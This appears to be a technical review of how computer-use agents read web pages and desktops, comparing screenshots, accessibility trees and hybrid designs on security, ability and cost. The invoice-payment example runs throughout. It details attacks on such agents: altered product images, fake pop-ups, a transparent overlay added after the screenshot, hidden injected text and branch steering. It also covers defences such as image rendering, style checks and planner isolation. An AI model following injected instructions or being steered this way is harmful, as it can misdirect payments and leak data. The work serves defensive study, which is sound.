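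All the agents received a list of page elements as well as the screenshot. The attack succeeded in 96.2 per cent of cases when the list came from an accessibility tree and 95.8 per cent when it consisted of numbered marks, so the list didn't protect these agents. The list can describe every offer correctly, but the model still uses the picture to choose between them. The study had no screenshot-only agent for comparison, so it can't show whether the list reduced the risk slightly. An agent that received only the accessibility tree would not be exposed to the altered pixels, unless the harness used another model to caption the images.

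The headline figure comes from page layouts that the researchers had also used to design the images. When the altered photo appeared in a new position or beside different products, the success rate fell by 2 to 5 percentage points on most types of site and by 5 to 8 on home-services sites. The photo's size had a larger effect. In a separate test, the attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the photo filled a tenth of the screenshot and 63 per cent when it filled a fiftieth.

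Transfer to models that the attacker had not used depended on how closely they were related:

| Model under attack | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Later version or close relative of the model used to design the image | 81.2–93.5 |
| Model from a different family | 4.5–23.8 |

An attacker would therefore need to know roughly which model the company uses. The pop-ups, by contrast, worked across model families because every model can read them. The WebMirage tests are weak evidence about current commercial models because they used only open models, most of them several generations old.

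Each colour value in the altered image could differ from the original by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The researchers chose this limit to keep the images looking similar, but they didn't test whether people notice the change.

Several defences failed because they checked for signs that the attacks did not show. A detector for injected text left the success rate at 86.5 per cent, and a program that assesses the risk of each action had no effect because clicking on a product is an ordinary action. Compressing every product image lowered the rate to 75.2 per cent but also made the agent fail about one in ten normal tasks. Replacing the short element labels with random codes cut successful attacks from 93.8 to 11.7 per cent in one set of shopping tasks, but the agents then completed only 15.9 per cent of those tasks when no attack was present. Training models to use such codes might restore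 their performance, but nobody knows whether the protection would remain.

### Changing the page after the screenshot

An agent needs time to process a screenshot before it clicks, and an attacker can use that delay to choose what the click does. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured the delay for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks and found that it averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. In Chen and Wang's experiment, the balloon's movement during a similar delay caused missed clicks even without an attacker.

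Xu assumes that the attacker already runs code in the user's desktop session, for example through a malicious application or browser extension. This is a demanding condition, and such code could do harm in other ways, but the attack doesn't require administrator rights.

One attack used a checkout page with a "Place Order" button. A second after the agent took a screenshot, the attacker's code activated a transparent layer over the whole page, leaving every pixel on the screen unchanged. When the agent clicked the button, the layer received the click and sent the form to the attacker's address instead of the shop's. The attack worked in all 45 trials with Claude Opus 4.6, all 45 with Qwen3.6-plus and 91 per cent of trials with GPT-4o. The screenshot contained no sign of the attack, so a better model would not have helped.

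Another attack raised a hidden window over the button after the agent took its screenshot. It succeeded every time with Claude but never with Qwen, which clicked just outside the window. An attacker who knew where Qwen tends to click could have moved the window to cover that spot.

Xu's defence takes a second screenshot just before the click and compares it with the first, around the target and across the screen. It also checks for new windows. With Claude, the defence stopped attacks that visibly changed the screen in all 180 trials. It raised no false alarms in 30 harmless trials and added less than a tenth of a second per action. It stopped the transparent layer attack in one trial in 45, and only because an unrelated browser animation changed the picture.

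Xu didn't test an agent that reads the DOM or accessibility tree, but a tree can become outdated in the same way. If the harness captured the tree before the layer became active, the model would choose the Pay button from an outdated description. Even if the model's reference leads to the genuine button, the attacker's code can change where the form is submitted, so that pressing the button sends the payment details to the wrong place.

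A harness could use structured data as a check, recording the page's elements and form addresses with the observation and reading them again just before the click. Xu proposes checking the DOM as future work. A short gap would remain between the check and the click, and code with enough control over the browser might falsify what the harness reads.

### Turning untrusted text into an image

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) found that the same malicious instruction is usually less effective in an image than in text, although the attacks so far make images look more dangerous. The paper attributes the difference to training, in which models learn to follow instructions mainly through text, while images mostly appear as something to describe.

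In the first experiment, six models received pairs of harmless but contradictory instructions, such as to reply in French and to reply in German, with one given as text and the other in an image. Each model followed almost every instruction when it was given alone, whether as text or in an image. When given both, the models were between 2 and 300 times as likely to follow the text.

The researchers used this preference as a defence. The harness draws all untrusted text, such as an email or a tool's response, as black letters on a white background and sends the model only the image. The user's request and the developer's instructions stay as text. For the invoice agent, an extractor could still extract the supplier's comment field, but the model would receive it as an image.

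The researchers first tested ten models with seven fixed attack texts, placed in documents and in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. They then used adaptive attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Two automated methods searched for more effective wording, as did seven experts, who spent 144 hours on it. These searches targeted both text and images. The researchers pooled the resulting attacks and counted a case as a success if any of them worked. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded for the six models in both sets of tests, first with text and then with images.

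| Model | Documents, fixed attacks | AgentDojo, fixed attacks | Banking, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 14.3 → 11.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 → 0 | 1.5 → 0.8 | 97.6 → 9.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 → 0 | 0.8 → 0 | 19.0 → 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0 → 0 | 29.2 → 7.7 | 83.3 → 31.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4 → 7.1 | 50.8 → 12.3 | 77.8 → 40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100 → 46.4 | 90.0 → 49.2 | 100 → 97.8 |

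Showing the attacker's text as an image never raised the attack success rate for any of the ten models. This is good evidence that passing an attacker's text to a model as text can increase the risk. But the benefit of using images varied greatly. Under adaptive attack, Claude Haiku 4.5 became much safer, the two models that already resisted text attacks well gained little, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite remained almost defenceless.

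The defence also affects how well models do ordinary work. On AgentDojo without attacks, most of the ten models completed about as many tasks as before, though Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fell from 100 to 90.8 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 80.8 to 87.7. With attacks present, the change in completion rate ranged from a loss of 14.4 percentage points for Grok 4.3 to a gain of 9.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On customer-service tasks, the three models tested lost 0.9 to 2.1 points. On software repairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 66 to 57 per cent and GPT-5.4 mini from 66 to 56, while Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 65. The cost of using the models rose by 26 to 55 per cent on the customer-service and software-repair tasks.

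Misread characters caused some of the losses on software, and they would matter for payments too. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to copy text from the AgentDojo images, Claude Haiku 4.5 reproduced 92.7 per cent of items such as amounts, account numbers and web addresses exactly, compared with 100 per cent from text. Many of the errors were in long numbers. Three models got the number of digits wrong in one account number with a run of zeros. But the harness still has the original text, so it can check the account number in the payment form against that text.

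A model's resistance to image attacks depends on how developers train it. In one experiment, training three open models on harmless instructions in images, with no attacks in the data, raised the success rate of image attacks by 13 to 19 percentage points. Training a model to work with screenshots could have a similar effect, so a company would have to retest for image attacks whenever it changed models.

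The study also doesn't show that screenshots are safe. When the harness draws the image, an attacker controls the words but not the font, layout or pixels. In a screenshot of the supplier's portal, the attacker may also control the font, layout and pixels in part of the page. Zhang and colleagues state that their defence doesn't protect against untrusted content that is already an image.

### What a reviewer can find afterwards

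If a payment goes wrong, the reviewer's chance of finding the cause depends on the type of attack and on what the harness saved.

| Attack | What the stored observation shows | What else the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a tree | The attacker's exact words | Nothing more to find the text |
| Pop-up with harmless wording | A routine-looking notice | The button's address, from the page's code or a log of requests |
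| Altered pixels | An ordinary picture | The exact image, and tests with the same model |
| Page changed after the observation | The correct page | The page's code at the time of the click, or a log of requests |

A text search of the stored observations finds hidden instructions, and it still works with the defence in *Render Before Reading* if the harness stores the text it used to draw each image. To search for pop-ups in screenshots, the company has to run character recognition first, and a search for "session has expired" will also return genuine notices. The page address is better evidence. In the pop-up benchmark, Zhang and colleagues determined success from page addresses, the agent's actions and the websites' request logs, without having a model judge any images.

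Altered pixels are much harder to find. A reviewer who opens the marketplace screenshot sees several packets of paper, and the agent's choice of one may look reasonable. When the item was irrelevant to the request, WebMirage's altered images attracted clicks only 1.8 to 3.0 per cent of the time, so the agent's other runs would probably look normal. The marketplace may also have no clean copy for comparison, because the seller uploaded the altered one.

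The reviewer can replace the suspect photo and rerun the model several times. If the agent stops choosing that seller, the photo influenced the decision, but an honest photo of a better product could have had the same effect. Since compression weakened WebMirage, a harness that compresses screenshots to save space may destroy part of the evidence. If the reviewer identifies an altered image file, the company can search for its hash in other stored captures, provided the harness saved the original files as well as screenshots.

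After the transparent-layer attack, even a perfect copy of the screenshot is misleading. It shows the genuine checkout page, with the recorded click in the middle of the "Place Order" button. The agent in Xu's tests also reported that it had clicked that button. The evidence of the attack is the outgoing request, which went to the attacker's address.

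## What structured reading costs in ability, coverage, time and money

Structured input makes a payment easier to investigate, but the company also needs an agent that can finish the job at a reasonable price. To measure how much ability an agent loses with a given input, researchers have to give the same model the same tasks and change only what it reads, though other things usually change too.

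### The same model with different inputs

*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) found an unusually large gap between working from an accessibility tree and working from screenshots. In the researchers' harness, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 51.9 per cent of tasks from the tree and 14.8 per cent from screenshots. The 135 tasks, such as asking an insurer to approve a treatment, ran on copies of a patient record system, two insurers' portals and a fax service. A task counted as complete only if the agent got every part right.

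The two versions of the agent differed in more than their input. The tree listed the whole page, whereas a screenshot showed only the visible part. The tree agent also had special operations for downloading and uploading files, which the screenshot agent's instructions didn't list. The tree identified each element by its `data-testid`, a label developers add so automated tests can find it. Bedi and colleagues note that real hospital and insurance systems don't usually expose such labels.

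The harness explains part of the gap. With Anthropic's own computer-use toolset, the same model completed 36.3 per cent of tasks from screenshots. The contrast was sharpest for 15 medical equipment orders, all of which involved handling documents. Opus 4.6, using screenshots, completed none of them in the researchers' harness and 11 with Anthropic's toolset. Steel.dev, which maintains a leaderboard for the benchmark, adds that agents in the researchers' harness passed 90 per cent when given instructions written for each task, so much of the difficulty lay in knowing the procedure.

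*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes a more tightly controlled comparison. Its 2,910 tasks each test one part of a web page, such as a date picker or a slider, and take a person about five seconds on average. In one task, the agent has to filter a table of invoices to show late payments in euros without touching two similar tables beside it. The results table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed in a single harness.

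| Model | Tree and screenshot | Screenshot with numbered marks | Screenshot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 78.5 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 74.7 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7 | 73.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0 | 54.4 | 50.5 |

Since the first column includes a screenshot, the comparison shows what a tree adds to a screenshot, not how well a tree works alone. The agents also clicked by element number in the first two columns and by coordinates in the third. Without the tree and the numbers, GPT-5 mini scored 34 percentage points lower and GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher.

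GPT-5.4's advantage without the tree depended on how cluttered the page was. On uncluttered pages it completed 86.1 per cent of tasks from screenshots and 81.6 per cent with the tree. On moderately cluttered pages it completed 72.6 per cent from screenshots and 82.3 per cent with the tree. Averaged over the models, moderate clutter lowered the completion rate by 14.3 points for screenshot agents and 0.2 for tree agents. A supplier's portal with three tables, a side panel and a row of small buttons is closer to the cluttered case.

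On desktop software, the gap between using the tree and using screenshots was small for the one model tested. In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on the original OSWorld tasks with a tree, screenshots and the ability to run code. The agent scored 65.6 per cent with everything, 66.1 per cent without screenshots and mouse control, and 62.8 per cent without the tree. Every version kept the code tools, so an agent could often open a file directly instead of reading it on the screen. The choice of screen input therefore probably mattered less than it would on a supplier's website.

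### Whether the gap has narrowed

The clearest evidence that the gap between screenshots and the tree is narrowing comes from GPT-5 mini and the newer GPT-5.4 mini, two small models from the same company. From screenshots alone, GPT-5 mini completed 48.9 per cent of the component tasks and GPT-5.4 mini completed 77.1 per cent. With the tree, GPT-5 mini completed 83.1 per cent and GPT-5.4 mini completed 79.1 per cent. The gap therefore shrank from 34 points to 2, mostly because the newer model did better from screenshots.

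Newer models are also better at locating controls in screenshots. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7 per cent, compared with 76.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning*.

Most of the evidence for current models on long tasks comes from comparing scores between setups that differ in several ways. Shen and colleagues tested agents on OS-Omni, their six-platform benchmark, with screenshots only, so their results can't show what a tree would add. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a harder successor to OSWorld whose tasks take agents more than 250 steps on average, up from fewer than 30. Wang and colleagues ran their interface on it and listed scores from ordinary computer-use loops, most of which rely on screenshots.

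| Model | Input | Test | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Screenshots | OS-Omni | 68.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Screenshots | OS-Omni | 66.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Screenshots | OS-Omni | 58.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary loop | OSWorld 2.0, subset | 72.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tree, screenshots and code | OSWorld 2.0 | 72.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Ordinary loop | OSWorld 2.0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Tree, screenshots and code | OSWorld 2.0 | 72.1 |

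The OSWorld 2.0 scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks. Claude Opus 5 gained almost four points with the richer interface, and the cost per task fell from $28.43 to $22.67. The model was also given code tools and a different harness, so the tree may explain only part of the improvement. The two results for GPT-6 Astra are nearly equal, but OpenAI used a subset of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher still, at 77.9 per cent, according to Anthropic figures republished by Vellum, a software vendor. That result compares models, so it doesn't help a developer choose between inputs.

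OS-Omni shows that the best models, working from pixels alone, can now do well on one operating system and still do badly on another. Human testers completed 77.3 per cent of its tasks on average. On Linux, all three models in the table beat them, and Gemini 4 Argon reached 95.8 per cent. On iPhones, however, Gemini 4 Argon completed 18.8 per cent and the best model only 41.7, against 75.2 for people.

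The gap has narrowed a great deal for strong models on tidy pages, but clutter can widen it again. The controlled comparisons used older models, so it is still unknown how much a tree would help GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 on a crowded page.

### What a tree costs in time

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) found that building an accessibility tree took between 3 and 26 seconds, depending on how many elements the window contained. Rebuilding the tree before each of 20 steps would therefore take between one and almost nine minutes. The slowest applications included LibreOffice's word processor and spreadsheet, whose trees can contain thousands of nodes.

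The tree also adds thousands of tokens to each request, even though the researchers cut it off at 10,000 tokens. They tested Agent S2, an open-source agent running on GPT-4.1, with three inputs on one task per application. The table shows how many steps the agent took, up to a limit of 50, starting with the application where adding the tree saved the most steps.

| Application | Screenshot | Screenshot and tree | Screenshot, tree and numbered marks |
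|---|---|---|---|
| GIMP (image editor) | 49 | 17 | 12 |
| Operating system | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Chrome | 11 | 8 | 17 |
| VLC (media player) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| VS Code (code editor) | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 14 | 20 | 8 |
| LibreOffice Impress | 32 | 50 | 50 |
| LibreOffice Writer | 21 | 50 | 16 |
| LibreOffice Calc | 14 | 50 | 10 |

Adding the tree increased the number of steps in five applications and reduced it in three. In the three LibreOffice programs the agent hit the limit, which suggests that a large, truncated tree got in its way. In GIMP the tree cut the steps from 49 to 17, which is surprising because an image editor seems better suited to reading pixels. These numbers come from one task per application and a 2025 model, so they are largely anecdotal.

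In the later desktop experiment, by contrast, Wang and colleagues' agent was faster without screenshots (352 seconds per task) than without the tree (402 seconds). Their interface shortens the tree before sending it and, after an action, normally reports only what changed. Slow tree reading is therefore partly the result of how the harness is built, though a developer can't do much about an application that is slow to supply its tree.

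Agents spend most of their time running the model. In Abhyankar and colleagues' tests, planning and reviewing each step took 76 to 96 per cent of Agent S2's running time, depending on the application. An input that saves steps can therefore save more time than the few seconds needed to extract it. Pixel agents have also become faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task in simulations, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

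### What a 20-step task costs

The size of one observation is a poor guide to the bill, because many harnesses resend earlier observations at every step. If each observation contains *k* tokens and the harness keeps them all, the observations in *n* steps use

*k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2

input tokens. Twenty observations of 3,000 tokens each then cost 630,000 tokens instead of 60,000. Doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the total.

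Wang and colleagues' measurements allow a more realistic estimate for a 20-step invoice task. The first two rows come from their experiment with GPT-5.4, and the rest follows by arithmetic.

| | Tree and code | Screenshots and code |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per task | 909,000 | 1,051,000 |
| Steps per task | 32.2 | 33.3 |
| Input tokens per step | 28,300 | 31,600 |
| Input tokens for 20 steps | 565,000 | 632,000 |
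| Cost of 20 steps with GPT-5.4 | $1.52 | $1.69 |
| Input cost at $16 per million tokens | $9.04 | $10.11 |

The GPT-5.4 costs are the measured costs per task ($2.45 and $2.82) divided by the number of steps. The last row uses the fast-mode input price of a current model, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. It leaves out output tokens, which cost $80 per million, and assumes that Claude would divide the same content into the same number of tokens. A 20-step task has a shorter history than the 32-step average, so the true figures should be somewhat lower.

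On these numbers the tree saves about 10 per cent, or 17 cents per invoice with GPT-5.4. Caching can save far more, because each request repeats most of the one before, and Anthropic charges 20 cents per million tokens for input that its servers have already stored. If nine-tenths of the screenshot agent's input qualified for that rate, its cost would fall from $10.11 to about $1.12, an eighth of the cost of an agent that reads trees without caching. This ignores any charge for storing the input.

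Cost depends more on how the harness supplies the tree than on whether it uses one. CUA Driver, another open-source interface, returns a tree and a screenshot together by default. With the same model and tasks, it used 2.18 million input tokens and cost $5.65 per task, about twice as much as either version in the table. Wang and colleagues' full interface also offers both, but it provides a screenshot only when the model requests one. That agent used slightly more tokens per step than the other two versions but finished in 28.6 steps, at $2.52 per task.

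Failed attempts also cost money, so the company should divide the cost per attempt by the success rate to get the cost per completed task. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 80 of 100 web tasks for $580.87 with Browser Use's library, which works mainly from the DOM. That is $5.81 per attempt and $7.26 per completed task, so structured reading can still cost a lot when the model is expensive.

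### Where no usable structure exists

Accessibility trees have other gaps besides canvases. Wang and colleagues note that a visible control may not correspond to a single element, and that long lists may leave out rows until they appear on the screen. If the supplier's portal lists 200 invoices this way, the tree may not contain number 180 until the agent scrolls down to it, and an extractor that reads the tree once will report that the invoice doesn't exist.

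Remote screens are even harder for extractors to read. In 12 of the OS-Omni tasks, a desktop computer displays an Android phone in a window, and the agent has to work on both and move files between them. The desktop's accessibility tree would normally describe that window but not the buttons inside it, because the computer receives only a video of the phone. Working from screenshots, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 10 of the 12 tasks, the same rate as the human testers, and GPT-6 Astra completed seven. A company that reaches its accounting system through a remote desktop has the same problem. It can install an extractor on the remote machine if it has permission, but a supplier is unlikely to grant that.

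Agents also need a picture to read charts published as images, but for some controls neither the tree nor a screenshot is enough. In Guan and colleagues' study, agents completed 53.8 per cent of tasks involving sliders and other controls that need precise positioning when they used the tree, and 56.2 per cent when they used screenshots. People usually need only one or two movements for these tasks. The agents usually located the right slider but couldn't work out how far to drag it.

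Pixels are available wherever there is a screen, but an agent may not be able to use them well. *MedCUA-Bench* (2026) tested 23 agents on medical software using only screenshots. The best completed 54.2 per cent of tasks overall. On OpenEMR, a real open-source system for patient records, every model completed less than 9 per cent of tasks.

### Keeping extractors working

Upkeep depends on how specific the extractor is. A general one that returns the accessibility tree needs no site-specific code, though its maintainers have to keep up with browser changes and correct its filtering rules. An extractor that returns "total" and "due date" from one supplier's portal depends on the structure of the portal's pages. If the supplier redesigns them, someone has to notice, repair the code and retest it on stored invoices.

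Benchmarks mostly leave out the work of updating extractors when interfaces change. The sites in HealthAdminBench never change, and Bedi and colleagues warn that frequent updates to real interfaces may make agents that rely on element identifiers less dependable. Given the error rates in the WebAIM data, a company also can't count on wider use of accessibility labels to reduce this work.

Suppose a portal-specific extractor saved the 17 cents per invoice in the example above, and each redesign required $170 in repairs. The company would have to process 1,000 invoices between redesigns to break even. A good extractor might save much more per invoice by replacing a dozen steps with one call. But for a supplier that sends one invoice a month, the token savings would never cover the repairs, and the company would need another reason to maintain the code, such as fewer wrong payments or a better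 audit trail.

Screenshot agents avoid most of this work because a capable model can usually still find a button that has moved. They still need maintenance, since a new model version can read the same page differently and the company has to test it again. The same round of testing covers all suppliers, which favours screenshot agents for a company with hundreds of portals and few invoices from each.

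### Pixels first or structure first

Yutori, the company whose bug reports included the unrecognised citation button, argues that agents should use screenshots. It says they work on every site, show the agent what users see, and become more useful with each new model. Zhao, of Microsoft's Edge team, argued at W3C that agents should use functions declared by the site first and vision last. Yutori sells agents and Microsoft makes a browser, so neither is neutral.

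The evidence most clearly supports Yutori's claim about improvement. The jump from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5.4 mini came from better use of pixels and didn't require developers to rewrite any websites. The scores on iPhones and OpenEMR show that Yutori's claim of generality holds for what agents can access, but not for how well they perform. Seeing what users see lets an agent work through a remote screen, but it also exposes the agent to the clutter that lowered screenshot agents' scores by 14 points and tree agents' scores by almost nothing.

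Zhao's proposal would remove work that even a model that reads pixels very well still has to do, such as finding the date in a calendar or deciding which figure is the amount due. But it depends on website owners to provide the functions. WebMCP, the main attempt to provide them, was still in trials in November 2026, and a supplier has little reason to build them for one customer's agent. For now, most structured reading uses trees that developers made for other purposes, so the results above are weak evidence of how well purpose-built functions would perform.

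Both camps appeal to *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Yutori applies this argument to hand-written rules for reading pages. Wang and colleagues apply it to the screen and mouse, which were designed for people, and conclude that restricting a model to them may hold it back.

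Models with access to both the tree and screenshots also differ in which they use. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 used the tree for 80 per cent of its calls to the desktop tools and Grok 4.7 for 68 per cent, while Gemini 3.8 Flash divided its calls almost equally. Claude Opus 5.5 used screenshots and the mouse for 94 per cent. A harness built around one input would suit some of these models much better than others, and a company that changed models might have to reconsider which input to use.

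## Designs that combine extractors and models

Developers who give an agent both a tree and a screenshot must also decide how the harness uses them. It can rely on the tree and use the screenshot only where the tree is inadequate. It can read the page from both and compare the results. It can also hide the page from the model that plans the task and have a separate model answer narrow questions about the page. For the company paying invoice 2041, these designs prevent different mistakes and leave different records.

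### Structure first, with pixels as a fallback

Tactile, a desktop tool layer by Liu and colleagues, tries three sources in a fixed order. It starts with the accessibility tree, which supplies names, roles, states and the actions each element supports. If visible text is a better guide, such as when a button has no name in the tree, Tactile runs character recognition and uses the position of the text. Where neither source works, such as in canvases and remote desktops, the model has to use the screenshot.

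The model receives a ranked list of candidates, each with its role or text, position, available actions and a label for its source. On the invoice page, the Pay button might come from the tree, supported by a matching line of recognised text. A total drawn on a canvas would appear only as recognised text with a position. Tactile merges two sources only if they point to the same target.

The model picks a candidate, and the harness decides how to act on it. If the tree lists a press action for the Pay button, the harness uses that action instead of clicking on a screen position. It then rereads the screen to check for a change, such as a closed dialog. If it finds no clear evidence, it records the step as weakly verified. Tactile's rules also split high-risk actions into locating, drafting, checking and submitting.

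The trace lets a reviewer separate five kinds of failure:

| Failure | Example on the invoice page |
|---|---|
| Target absent | No source contains the total |
| Filtered out | The full record contains the total, but the model's list does not |
| Misranked | The list puts the net amount above the total |
| Wrong action | The model picks the Pay button, but the harness clicks where a press action was needed |
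| Not verified | The harness submits the payment but can't confirm it |

A model may also choose the net amount even when the total is listed first. The trace then shows which candidate the model chose, but not why.

On tasks based on the macOSWorld benchmark, OpenAI's Codex completed 41.1 per cent without Tactile and 50.0 per cent with it. The rate rose from 45.2 to 55.3 per cent on applications with good accessibility data, and from 27.8 to 33.3 per cent on those with poor data. These percentages are consistent with a set of about 150 tasks, roughly 36 of them on applications with poor data, so the gain on those may be only two tasks.

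A comparison across four agents favours Tactile more. Each agent attempted 96 tasks once without Tactile and once under each of two settings with it. The "with Tactile" score takes the best of the three results for each task, so it can never be lower than the score without Tactile. The extra attempts alone would tend to raise it, because agents' results vary between runs. On this measure, Codex rose from 38.5 to 50.0 per cent and Claude Code from 33.3 to 43.8, while Goose gained two tasks. Liu and colleagues describe the score as an upper bound.

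Designs that fall back from an extractor to a model are weakest at deciding when to fall back. *Coati* (2026) describes an Android agent that uses the tree when it contains enough labelled, visible and usable elements, and otherwise has a model turn the screenshot into a list. An agent following such a rule could miss an "Invoice withdrawn" notice drawn on a canvas, because the rest of the page can supply enough elements that the harness never sends the screenshot to the model.

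A wrong label causes the same problem, because the tree looks complete. An attacker might exploit the fallback by leaving part of a page unlabelled so that the harness reads pixels the attacker controls. Liu and colleagues list stronger consistency checks between the tree, recognised text and screenshot as future work.

### Comparing two readings of the same page

An agreement check compares two readings and then lets the run continue, raises a flag or stops it. The simplest kind compares a page's text with the way the browser displays it. *The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) describes a browser extension that does this before any text reaches the main model. The extension gets the computed style of each piece of text from the browser and blocks the page if any text is almost transparent or has a font size near zero. A language model then checks for manipulative wording. Finally,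 fixed rules block requests to unapproved websites and changes that the user's task doesn't call for.

Lan and Kaul tested the layers on 677 attacks:

| Active layers | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Style check | 86.9 |
| Style check and language model | 39.2 |
| Style check, language model and rules on requests | 0.9 |

The style check stopped only 89 attacks, although about 240 relied on visual hiding. One likely reason is that the prototype focused on transparency and font size, while some attacks placed text behind other elements. The check takes well under a millisecond, but the other layers stopped most of the attacks that the system blocked.

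In another test, the attackers knew how the defence worked, and the style check caught none of their 300 attacks. The later layers stopped all but two, which both phrased a harmful request in polite business language. The complete system also blocked 1.7 per cent of harmless tasks, and it can't detect instructions inside images.

Lan and Kaul exempt standard accessibility features such as `aria-label`. This keeps useful labels but would probably also let through an instruction hidden in the Pay button's description.

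Pages that aren't meant to deceive agents also contain mismatches. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) collected 225 of them from real websites. Some were labels that had nothing in common with the visible text. Others appeared because a clock or counter changed during the brief wait between saving the DOM and taking the screenshot. A harness that captures the tree and the screenshot a second apart would raise similar false alarms, which a person or a model would then have to sort. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), which looks for text that websites show only to AI agents, a small model sorts the longer passages and people review the suspicious ones.

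Developers can test an extractor more directly by hiding an element and checking whether the screenshot changes. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) did this for 10,571 listed elements on 240 app screens. The screenshot didn't change in 10 cases and changed faintly in 79. This test finds listed elements that nobody can see, but it can't find a notice that is on the screen and missing from the list. To look for these omissions, one of the researchers compared 15 screens with their lists by eye and found no differences. The method needs a new screenshot for every element, so it is better suited to testing an extractor than to checking a live payment.

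Pixels can also show things that a structured list omits. On the Linux desktop that Xu tested, the list of open windows didn't include notification banners, but comparing whole screenshots detected them.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested two agreement checks in which models make the comparison. In one, the DOM consistency check, a model receives the DOM, the instruction and another model's proposed click position, and looks for a mismatch. The check caught a fake cookie notice in a simple advertising banner because the DOM marked that area as an advertisement. It failed with a banner format that lets advertisers supply their own code, because the attacker could replace the marking.

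In the consensus check, a second model, usually from another company, compares the screenshot with the first model's answer. The check could not reliably distinguish fake cookie notices from real ones without also rejecting legitimate steps. When the researchers altered a banner's pixels so that the first model chose the wrong link and gave a believable reason for it, the second model accepted the answer, even at a strict setting that caused many false alarms.

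A reviewer can recompute a style check from the stored page, but not a model's verdict that two readings agree.

### Keeping the planner away from the page

Foerster and colleagues used both checks inside a stricter design, which later papers call CaMeL-CUA. A planning model receives the user's request and a list of available operations, but nothing from the screen. It writes a complete program before the run starts. A separate model then reads the screen and answers the program's questions, such as where a button is or whether a login page is open. For the supplier's portal, the program might be:

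1. Open the portal and find invoice 2041.
2. If a cookie notice covers the page, close it.
3. Ask the reading model for the total, as a number.
4. If the total is above 1,000 euros, request a manager's approval and stop.
5. Otherwise, pay the total to the account in the company's records.

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction on the page for the agent to email the company's bank statements to a stranger. The reading model may receive the instruction, but it can't add a step to the program, and the program contains no step for sending email. The agent therefore can't send the statements, even if no model recognises the attack.

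However, the planner has to anticipate everything the agent might encounter. On OSWorld, the desktop test, the programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, and roughly half of their steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

Foerster and colleagues report that the design retains up to 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models. Without isolation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of 339 automatically scored tasks. With isolation, it solved 62 of those 109 (57 per cent) in at least one of five attempts, and 31 (28 per cent) on the first attempt. The lower figure is more relevant to the invoice, because a company can't let an agent try a payment five times and keep the best result. The comparison somewhat understates the isolated agent's relative performance, because the unprotected agent would probably not solve all 109 tasks again either.

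### How false readings choose the wrong step

Isolation fixes the possible steps, but the reading model's output still determines which of them the agent takes. If the model returns 1.25 as the total instead of 1250, the program skips the approval in step 4 and pays 1.25 euros in step 5. The agent then breaks the company's rule even though every action it took was in the plan.

An attacker can cause such errors deliberately, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Most plans for web tasks include a step for closing cookie notices, so a fake notice in an advertisement can make the agent click through to the attacker's site even though the agent is following its program exactly.

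Even if the program takes the right branch, the agent can click the wrong control. In *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026), a program was meant to upvote a forum post, but malicious content on the page misled the model that locates controls, and the agent downvoted a different post in four of five runs. On the supplier's portal, the equivalent would be clicking "Dispute invoice" instead of "Pay".

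Restricting the type of answer doesn't solve this, because 1.25 is a valid number. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) argue in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* that even one yes-or-no answer can make the planner take a harmful branch.

### Letting the planner see more

Newer designs give the planner some information about the page. Choudhary and colleagues' system, also called Secure-CUA, covers untrusted areas such as customer reviews and advertisements before the planner receives the screen. The planner then writes a small program for only the next action, so it doesn't have to predict the whole task. The model that locates the button uses the same partly covered screen, so a misleading advertisement can't redirect the click.

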